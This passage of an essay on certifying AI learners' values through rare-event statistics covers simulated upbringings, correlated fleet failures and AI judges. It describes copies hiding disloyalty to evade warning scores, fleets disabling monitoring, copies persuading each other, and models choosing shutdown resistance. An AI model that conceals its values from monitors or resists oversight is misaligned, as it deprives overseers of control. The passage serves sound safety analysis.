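Aviation engineers have long wanted much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider flight software that must have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

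The two NASA engineers also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the test. Reliability growth models use the pattern of past repairs to predict the failure rate after the next one. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years of testing. Estimates for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and all of them depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data.

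Butler and Finelli make one exception, for a system that acts rarely and that testers can run quickly. Flight software may receive ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours. If it instead received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days.

Simulated upbringings fit half of this exception. A company may need only a few dozen real upbringings in a decade, so it can accept a higher failure rate per upbringing than an aircraft designer can accept per input. But Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually do more work on each input, and that checking the answers takes time too. Upbringings are an extreme case of both, since simulating one costs millions of dollars and judging the result may take days of human work. Showing a failure rate of 1 in a billion would take three billion simulated upbringings,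 which all the world's AI chips would need about 29,000 years to run at the earlier estimate of computing speed.

Regulators have handled this limit differently. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate protection. Civil aviation guidance set no number for software errors and called for good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider that practice worthwhile but think it falls far short of demonstrating the required reliability. A developer of brain-like AI could follow the nuclear example and claim only what it can test, but testing a claim of 1 in 10,000 would still require 30,000 simulated lives and cost $210 billion.

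More efficient methods of estimating rare failures might reduce the number of runs needed, and the next section covers them. Plain counting has already been tried on a large scale on the roads.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, their makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

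That is the easiest case. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for a test to have an 80% chance of proving them safer, and 215 billion if the rate were only 5% below.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo's record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless. Even if this were the only death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 4.7 divided by 271.3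 million, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports about 3 crashes that caused death or serious injury, 95% fewer than the 58 it would expect from human drivers. The exact upper bound for 3 events is 7.8/n, or about 0.03 such crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so even at the upper bound the cars' rate is about a seventh of the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by car insurers, independently estimates 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police.

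These results come from a particular distribution of roads. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Clubic reports that in Austin the insurers' researchers found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Waymo also kept updating its software as the miles accumulated, so the record combines results from several versions, as if a developer had pooled runs from versions 3.8 to 4.2 of a learning algorithm.

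Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts a lifetime of driving at 850,000 miles. By that figure, Waymo's distance equals about 320 driving lifetimes, roughly a tenth of the reference test. Waymo could collect those miles quickly because thousands of its cars drive at once, passengers pay for the trips, and a serious crash is usually obvious within seconds.

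Miles are also easy to divide among cars, since the risk in one mile depends little on how many miles the same car has already driven. Upbringings can't be divided this way, because a thousand copies that each live for one week have about 19 years of experience between them, but none has reached its second week. Even a full 320 driving lives would be little evidence about upbringings, because Waymo's cars share software that has already been trained, so their miles test the finished driver and not the process that produced it.

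## Estimating rare bad outcomes with fewer runs

Plain counting needs so many runs because almost none of them end in a bad outcome. Rare-event estimation concentrates the runs on the upbringings most likely to go wrong, then corrects for that concentration so that the result still estimates the failure rate under the original upbringing distribution.

The two main families of methods, importance sampling and splitting, date from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). Extreme value theory instead extrapolates from the worst results so far. None of these methods can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce.

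### Raising more copies in risky worlds

In importance sampling, testers deliberately draw too many risky upbringings and then give each of them less weight in the count. They need the original distribution D, a second distribution Q that favours risky upbringings, and the probability of any upbringing under both. They draw n upbringings from Q, raise one copy in each, and judge it. The estimate is

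estimate of p = (1/n) × the sum of w(u) × c over all runs, with w(u) = D(u)/Q(u)

Here c is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one. The weight w(u) is the likelihood ratio, so if Q makes some kind of upbringing 18 times as common as it is under D, each failure there counts as 1/18 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as Q could draw every upbringing that could produce a failure.

Suppose 1% of upbringings are harsh and 5% of the copies raised in them turn out badly, while the rate for all other copies is 0.01%. Then

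p = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,670. Suppose also that the developer wants a relative error of 20%, meaning that the estimate's standard deviation is a fifth of p. The relative error of plain counting is about 1/√(np), so it needs roughly 42,000 runs. The best split between the two groups needs about a quarter as many.

| | Plain sampling | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 42,000 | 10,200 |
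| Harsh upbringings | 420 | 1,840 |
| Ordinary upbringings | 41,580 | 8,360 |
| Expected bad copies, harsh | 21 | 92 |
| Expected bad copies, ordinary | 4 | 0.8 |
| Weight of a harsh run | 1 | 0.055 |
| Weight of an ordinary run | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cost at $7 million per life | $290 billion | $71 billion |

The saving is no greater than this because ordinary upbringings still take up 82% of the runs. They fail very rarely, but they are so common under D that they account for a sixth of p. A developer could skip them only by assuming they are safe.

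Oversampling doesn't lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate if every copy turns out well. That bound is 3/n for n plain samples, but weighting multiplies it by the largest weight, because all the undetected failures might be in the group whose runs are weighted most heavily. With the split in the table, 3,000 good runs would give a bound of 0.12% instead of 0.1%. The extra harsh runs tighten the separate bound for harsh upbringings from about 10% to 0.6%. Importance sampling is therefore more useful for measuring a failure rate or finding failures to study than for lowering the overall bound when no run fails.

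It can also mislead a developer who guesses wrong about where the danger is. Suppose the developer worries most about harsh upbringings and makes 2,700 of 3,000 runs harsh, but ordinary copies fail 1 time in 1,000. The 300 ordinary runs then have a 74% chance of including no failure, in which case the estimate leaves out the largest part of p. If one ordinary copy fails, it counts 9.9 times and adds 0.33 percentage points to the estimate, more than three times the true figure. The average over many such tests is correct, but most developers would get a number that is too low.

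The weights also become unstable when testers change many factors at once. Suppose each of ten factors has one risky setting with a natural probability of 20%, and the testers raise all ten to 40%. A copy with none of the risky settings then has a weight of about 18, and a copy with all ten has a weight of about 0.001. To estimate the rate of a failure unrelated to these factors, the testers would need 4.7 times as many runs as with plain sampling.

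### Using weaker learners to find the danger

The best sampling distribution depends on q(u), the chance that a copy with upbringing u turns out badly:

Q(u) is proportional to D(u) × √q(u)

In the example, √0.05 is about 22 times √0.0001, so testers should increase the odds of sampling a harsh upbringing about 22-fold. The rule uses a square root because testers can choose the upbringing but not the chance events within it. Sampling in proportion to q(u) itself would take too many runs away from very common upbringings that rarely cause failures.

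Nobody knows q(u) before the test. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) estimated the equivalent quantity for two simulated robots from failures earlier in their training. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other was a humanoid that failed if it fell over. During training, the researchers recorded each starting condition (such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose), how far training had progressed, and whether the robot failed. They then trained a neural network on this record to predict failures. The early versions of the robots failed often enough for the network to learn which starting conditions were hard.

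To search for a failure in the finished robot, they drew many starting conditions, tried only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot failed. The table gives the median results for five trained robots of each kind.

| | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes to find a failure, guided | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

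The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes. Random testing for another 300,000 would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure, because the sample had to include every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues wanted the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time. For driving, this took 750 guided episodes instead of 11,000 plain ones. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000. They also used the guided estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. They couldn't rank 36 of these by plain testing, because none of the 36 had failed. The guided estimates led them to a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by plain testing.

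A developer of brain-like AI could train a failure predictor on smaller learners. If a learner a thousandth the size of a brain costs a thousandth as much to run, one life costs about $7,000, and a million lives cost as much as 1,000 full-sized ones. A million lives would probably include plenty of failures to train the predictor on.

The method relies on weak and strong learners failing in similar circumstances, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the learners' failures look nothing alike. A small learner might turn cruel mainly during famines, while a large one might turn bad mainly in comfortable villages where it has time to work out which lies succeed. The predictor would then send most of the runs to the wrong villages. Retrying the exact conditions that caused earlier failures isn't enough either. For one of the humanoids, this found no failures because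 the robot had learned to handle those poses.

The researchers suggest ways to guard against a poor predictor. Their humanoid predictor assigned higher risks to starting conditions unlike any it had seen. They also recommend running plain sampling alongside guided sampling, which at most doubles the number of runs needed. If half of the upbringings in a certification test come straight from D, no weight can exceed 2, and a perfect record still supports a bound of 6/n.

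### Branching the learners that show warning signs

Multilevel splitting works even when testers don't know which upbringings are dangerous. They need a warning score, a number that rises as a learner gets closer to turning bad. For example, the score could be the share of recent chances to profit from a lie in which the learner lied. They also need to save a learner together with its world and restart both from that moment with new random events, which is possible because the upbringing is simulated.

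Suppose the testers set thresholds for the score at ages 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and the last threshold is their definition of a bad value outcome. They would proceed as follows:

1. Raise 1,000 copies to age 4 and record the fraction whose score passes the threshold.
2. Save those copies and duplicate them until there are 1,000 again. Stop the others.
3. Give each duplicate fresh random events, run it to age 8, and record the fraction that passes the next threshold.
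4. Repeat this to age 20 and multiply the five fractions.

If Lᵢ means passing the threshold at stage i, the failure rate is

p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × P(L₃ given L₂) × P(L₄ given L₃) × P(L₅ given L₄)

If one copy in ten passes at each stage, p is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With n partial lives per stage, the relative error in the ideal case is

√(5 × 0.9 / (0.1 × n)) ≈ 21% for n = 1,000

The 5,000 partial lives last four years each, so together they take as much computing as 1,000 full lives and cost about $7 billion. Plain counting would need about 2.2 million full lives to reach the same accuracy and would cost more than $15 trillion.

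This ideal case assumes equal probabilities at every stage, which minimises the variance, as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains. Dividing the same life into many gentler stages would lower the error toward about 11%, but would require simulating more partial lives. The ideal case also assumes that the score captures everything that matters about a learner's past. Otherwise, some saved copies are much more likely than others to go wrong, and their descendants dominate the sample. Even in the ideal case, the 100 bad copies at the end would come from only about 33 of the original 1,000 early childhoods.

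Testers usually can't tell in advance where to put the thresholds. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) studies a version that finds them as it runs. Every simulation first runs to its end, and the algorithm ranks the simulations by their highest scores. It then removes the lowest-ranked simulation and replaces it with a copy of a better one, up to the point where the better one passed the removed simulation's highest score. The copy then continues from that point with fresh randomness. The algorithm repeats this until all the remaining simulations have reached the rare event.

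Bréhier and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is right on average for any score and any number of simulations. But with a poor score, most repetitions can give an estimate that is too low, offset by a few that are far too high. Statisticians call this apparent bias. In some of their experiments, the confidence intervals from two different scores didn't overlap until they had repeated the method many times. They recommend comparing results from several scores, since all of them should converge on the same answer. A certifier could compare a score for lying with one for cruelty, but each repetition would cost billions of dollars.

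### When a bad turn comes without warning

Splitting gives no advantage if copies turn bad suddenly. Suppose 1 copy in 1,000 becomes disloyal at 17 after a betrayal, with no earlier sign. In the five-stage test, only the descendants of copies that passed every earlier threshold reach that age. They represent 1 life in 10,000, so the test misses almost all the sudden failures. Its estimate of the failure rate would still be about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is about 100 times higher.

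The version that runs all the starting simulations to the end does a little better. Among 1,000 complete lives, the chance of at least one sudden failure is 63%, the same as with plain counting. Branching doesn't raise that chance, because there is no early stage from which a sudden failure becomes more likely.

Scoring copies on a visible sign such as lying could also lead testers to branch the wrong ones. In the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, early cheating was a poor predictor of when cheating took over.

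Concealment makes this worse because a learner that hides its disloyalty gets a low score, so the testers stop its run early and never see what it does with power. A score based on its internal states might help if the testers can read them. The perfect score would be each learner's probability of eventually turning bad, but anyone who could calculate that for a newborn copy would already know the failure rate.

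### Extrapolating from the worst copies

A developer may also want to know about failures too rare to occur in the number of runs it can carry out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for language models that answer far more queries after release than their developers can test. A query that usually gets a safe answer may still get a harmful one 1 time in 1,000. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger set of queries.

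A certifier could apply the method to copies instead of queries. Each copy would face its closing choice many times from the same saved state, and the share of bad choices would be its elicitation probability, e. If the ending lasts one day, 1,000 replays add less than three years to a 20-year run. The calculation then has these steps:

1. Convert each copy's e into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which rises with e.
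2. Take the ten copies with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to them: ln(share of copies scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n copies, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a given score is roughly linear in the score, but only far enough out in the tail.

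As a simplified example with two points, suppose that in a test of 1,000 copies, the worst copy makes the bad choice in 1% of its replays and the tenth-worst in 0.1%. The tenth-worst of 1,000 serves as an estimate of the worst of 100. As the number of copies rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln e therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The line implies that −ln e falls to two-thirds of its previous value with each further tenfold increase in the number of copies.

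| Number of copies | Chance that the worst copy makes the bad choice | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |
| 1 million | 26% | forecast |

Even the worst copy in this test makes the bad choice only 1 time in 100, so none would look alarming. But the forecast for a million copies includes one that makes the bad choice about a quarter of the time.

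Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test and deployment sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

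They also forecast whether different instructions to a model would lead it to choose options such as seeking power or resisting shutdown on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had pushed the model past 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

These are forecasts, though, and a certificate needs a bound. The line depends on only ten copies, so a different ten could change it a lot. It also can't account for a kind of failure that never appeared in the test. If the ten worst copies are all mildly selfish, the line shows how bad selfish copies can get, but not how bad loyal copies can become after a rare religious conversion. Jones and colleagues forecast to at most a thousand times the size of their tests, and they always drew the test queries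 and later queries from the same distribution.

### Tests on language models, and estimates that fall to zero

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave language models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

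To estimate such rates from fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

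Angell and colleagues also found that a harmless-looking change of wording could greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of complying with one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of complying with a reworded version. If learners are as sensitive to details of their upbringing, results from one exact upbringing will be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for many rewordings and used 30% of them to forecast the worst risks among the rest, with good results. They estimated the probability of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in.

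Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further and trained a model's own weights to make the rare event more common. They tested 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. Most were simple, such as a particular word appearing in a short passage, so that the researchers could calculate the true probabilities by another method. For one group of events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Even counting the training of the altered model, the gain for events in this range was more than 800-fold.

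The gains were much smaller for complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method reduced total computation 11-fold for the rarest event. For the most common one, with a probability of about 1 in 150, it needed about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling. A bad value outcome can probably arise in many more ways than three words can appear in a passage.

An altered model can also produce a dangerously low estimate. If it is trained too hard to cause the event, it settles on a few easy ways of doing so and almost never uses the others. The sample is then full of failures, but each has a tiny weight, and the ones that would have contributed most to the estimate never appear. The weights may still look steady, but Yang and colleagues warn that this can't certify that the sample hasn't missed other paths to the event. They reduce the risk by penalising the altered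 model for moving too far from the original, but this doesn't eliminate it.

Other methods can miss rare failures entirely. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a competing method that makes small changes to existing passages never found an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports the same problem with importance sampling over input texts, whose estimates for the rarest events were often exactly zero. A developer who didn't know the true rate couldn't tell from a zero estimate whether the design was safe or the search had failed.

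Parulekar and Liu avoid many of these zeros by applying multilevel splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. They wanted to estimate the probability that a random input makes a given word or word fragment the model's top choice. Their warning score is the model's output value for that word minus its highest value for any alternative. They start with typical patterns of activity, keep those with higher scores, and vary them until the word becomes the top choice. Because internal activity can change more gradually than text, which changes a whole word at a time, the score can guide the search toward the event in small steps.

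Parulekar and Liu tested small models of one, two and four layers on events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. On average, their estimates were closer to the truth than those of the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate. But their estimates were more scattered, and some were far too low. When they penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, the earlier method did better, so a certifier might choose it. They say that their method is not a safety certification, partly because there may be no real text that produces the activity it finds.

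### When every sample is a whole life

All of these experiments test a program that has already been trained. The researchers vary its inputs or sample its outputs, and each sample takes from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. In a certification test, each sample is a complete training run. Yang and colleagues used 38,400 samples to train a typical altered model before they made their first estimate. At $7 million each, that many training runs would cost $269 billion. If the 15,000 guided episodes for the humanoid were simulated lives, they would cost $105 billion, even if the failure predictor were free.

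The weights are also a problem. A language model's passage might contain 50 choices, so its weight is the product of 50 ratios. A learner that makes one choice per waking second makes about 420 million choices in 20 years. If testers altered the learner so that the probability of each choice changed by just 0.1%, randomly up or down, the changes would typically multiply or divide the weight of a whole life by hundreds of millions. A handful of lives would then determine the estimate.

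Testers could avoid this by altering only a few choices. Angell and colleagues do something similar by letting the unsafe model write the start of an answer and the original model finish it. In a simbox, the testers might pick ten moments in childhood when a learner could benefit from a lie and raise its chance of lying from 5% to 10% at each. The learner would still learn normally from whatever happened next. No life would have a weight above about 1.7, and more of the copies would discover early that lying can benefit them. This would make failures more common in the test if early lies turn copies bad, but it would not help reveal a copy that stayed honest until it had power.

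## When failures are correlated

The rule of three assumes that the reference test's 3,000 runs are independent. Runs that share a world or a judge provide less evidence, which weakens the bound. After release, thousands of copies read the same news and install the same updates, and this correlation can make bad copies turn up all at once rather than a few at a time.

### Thirty worlds are not 3,000

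Simulated worlds take work to build, so testers will want to reuse them. Suppose they write 30 templates, each with its own map, culture and history, and raise 100 copies in each with different caregivers and luck. Call the runs that share a template a world family. If one template's culture rewards betrayal, many copies in that family may turn bad together while the other 29 families look fine.

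Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with a formula that goes back to Leslie Kish:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same family. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second copy in a family is bad if the first one is. For the reference test, with 30 families of 100 runs, the formula gives:

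| Correlation within a family | Effective number of runs | Upper bound if none is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | about 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | about 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound 11 times as high. Raising more copies in the same worlds hardly helps, because at that correlation 30 families can never count for more than 300 runs. Using more templates does help: with 300 templates and ten runs in each, the test would count as about 1,600 runs, and with a new template for every run, ρ drops out of the formula.

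The testers can't determine from a perfect record which row of the table applies. To estimate ρ, they would have to see whether bad copies cluster in certain families, and they have no bad copies. They could look at an earlier version that failed often, but its failures may have had other causes. They could also check whether a graded score, such as how often each copy lied, clusters by family even though no copy failed.

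Even when ρ is known, the bound depends on how failures are spread across families. Suppose ρ is 0.1 because something very rarely ruins a whole family, while most bad copies turn bad independently. The 3,000 runs would probably have caught some of the independent failures, so the bound is only about 0.11%. Now suppose instead that about 11% of the copies in vulnerable families turn bad, and none do in other families. Thirty families could include no vulnerable ones even if 9.5% of all possible families were vulnerable, so the bound is about 1.0%. Kish's formula gives a bound close to this higher one, so it is a sensible default.

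Learners who grow up together also form a family, because they befriend and copy one another. All the runs in one simulator form a family as well, and comparing families can't reveal an error common to every simulation.

### Judges with the same blind spot

If a single judge can't recognise some kind of bad copy, it misses that kind in all 3,000 runs. A panel of AI judges may not fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. By Kish's formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent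 votes.

Better judges may be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each chose the better of two answers correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. If two judges of upbringings each missed 10% of bad copies and their misses were this strongly correlated, both would miss about 6% of bad copies, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Adding the second judge would therefore raise the share of bad copies caught from 90% to 94%, rather than to the 99% expected from independent judges.

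A judge can also share blind spots with the learner. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. This is a reason not to build the judges with the learning algorithm they are judging.

### Ten bad copies or ten thousand

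Suppose a developer releases 10,000 copies with an average failure rate of 0.1%, which means an average of ten bad copies whether or not failures are correlated. If the copies fail independently, about ten turn bad, and the chance of even 100 is negligible. If the only danger is a common cause that turns every copy bad, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 turn bad, and otherwise none do.

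The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It first draws a failure rate θ for the whole fleet from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then lets each copy fail independently with probability θ. To get an average rate p and a correlation ρ, the two parameters of the beta distribution must be

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For the fleet of 10,000, this gives:

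| Correlation | No bad copies | At least 100 bad | At least 1,000 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.01 | 63% | 2.4% | less than 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 94% | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Which row is worst depends on what bad copies can do. If each one embezzles $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million in every row, and an insurer could cover it. If 1,000 bad copies could together disable the monitoring that keeps the rest in check, only a correlated fleet is unsafe. The danger is greater at a correlation of 0.1 than at 1, because a cause that turns only a tenth of the fleet bad can occur more often for the same average number of bad copies. If a single bad copy could cause the worst harm, for example by releasing a pathogen, independence is the most dangerous case, because the fleet will almost certainly contain a bad copy.

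A certificate for the average still limits the damage a little. No matter how the failures cluster, the chance that at least 1,000 of the 10,000 copies turn bad is at most 1%, because a higher chance would push the average number of bad copies above ten. But a 1% chance is still high for a catastrophe.

### Why separately made programs fail together

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common failures by having several teams write the same program independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this works less well than it should. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on x. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, that is

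P(both fail) = p² + the variance of θ(x)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin has a 50% chance of tails, but the chance that both come up tails is 26%, not 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

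In a fleet, x could be an event that reaches every copy. Suppose 1 event in 100 turns 10% of copies bad and the others do no harm. The average failure rate per event is 0.1%, but the chance that two given copies both turn bad is 0.01%, which is 100 times what it would be if failures were independent. The failures are correlated even though the copies were raised separately and never interacted.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random cases. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about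 126 such cases. Eight failed together twice. Some of the shared faults were subtle, such as four programmers' assumption that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Programs from both universities shared faults, so similar teaching was not the whole explanation.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems that took a majority vote of three of these programs were still, on average, ten times as reliable as single programs. This improvement couldn't be calculated by multiplying failure rates.

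### Language models share mistakes too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

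More recent results support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

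Part of this sameness comes from the questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models all write alike and found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accordingly corrects for wrong answers that models in general tend to give. This correction helps in measuring how alike two models are, but it matters less for a fleet, because copies that all meet the same error-prone situation will fail together whatever the reason.

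*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for a fleet because it measures how often every model fails at once. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the 2.1% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The gap was absent for two models and grew as more were added. Chen also proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail. A developer could therefore measure the correlation between pairs of copies perfectly and still not know the chance that the whole fleet fails at once.

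All these models differ in code or training data, whereas copies in a fleet share their learning algorithm and drives, so we would expect the copies to be more alike. Hossain and colleagues found a little evidence for this when they trained two judges that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But these errors were fairly common wrong answers, and nobody has measured the correlation between rare failures of values.

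### What could turn a whole fleet

The same news can reach every copy within minutes. Suppose the developer announces that it will shut the fleet down next month. To predict the effect, the developer needs θ(x), the share of copies that such an event would turn bad. Littlewood and colleagues explain that software engineers can rarely measure θ(x), because it takes many independently written versions of one program. A developer that has finished the reference test already has 3,000 independently raised copies. It could save each copy's state and show every copy the same 100 events, restoring the saved state before each one. If each trial lasts a simulated day, the total is about 820 years of experience, which would cost roughly $190 million at the earlier price, far less than the $21 billion test. If no copy turned bad, the developer could say with 95% confidence that none of the 100 events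 turns more than about 0.25% of copies bad. However, a day may be too short for a copy to change its mind, and the trials don't cover events nobody thought to include.

An update is harder to test in advance because it doesn't exist yet, and a mistake in it reaches every copy. Repairs can also make copies more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes programs more reliable but may also make them less diverse. The usual precaution is to update a few copies first. If an update immediately turns 10% of copies bad, a trial on 100 copies will almost certainly include at least one bad copy. But a week-long trial won't reveal a change that takes a year to appear.

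Copies can also persuade one another. Suppose each bad copy converts R others on average before anyone stops it. If R is 0.5, ten original bad copies become about 20, and if R is 0.9, they become about 100. If R is above 1, bad behavior can spread through much of the fleet. In a simple epidemic model with R at 1.5, about 58% of the 10,000 copies end up bad. Persuasion therefore changes both the average failure rate and the correlation, and a certificate based on copies raised apart would be wrong about both.

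Failures are most correlated when copies merge what they learn. The memory sharing that Cannell proposes for simboxes would also reduce the number of chips a fleet needs, so a developer has a strong financial reason to let its copies share what they learn. He warns that too much sharing produces a "hivemind". If one copy discovers that lying works and the lesson goes into the shared memory, every copy learns it.

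### Simulating whole populations

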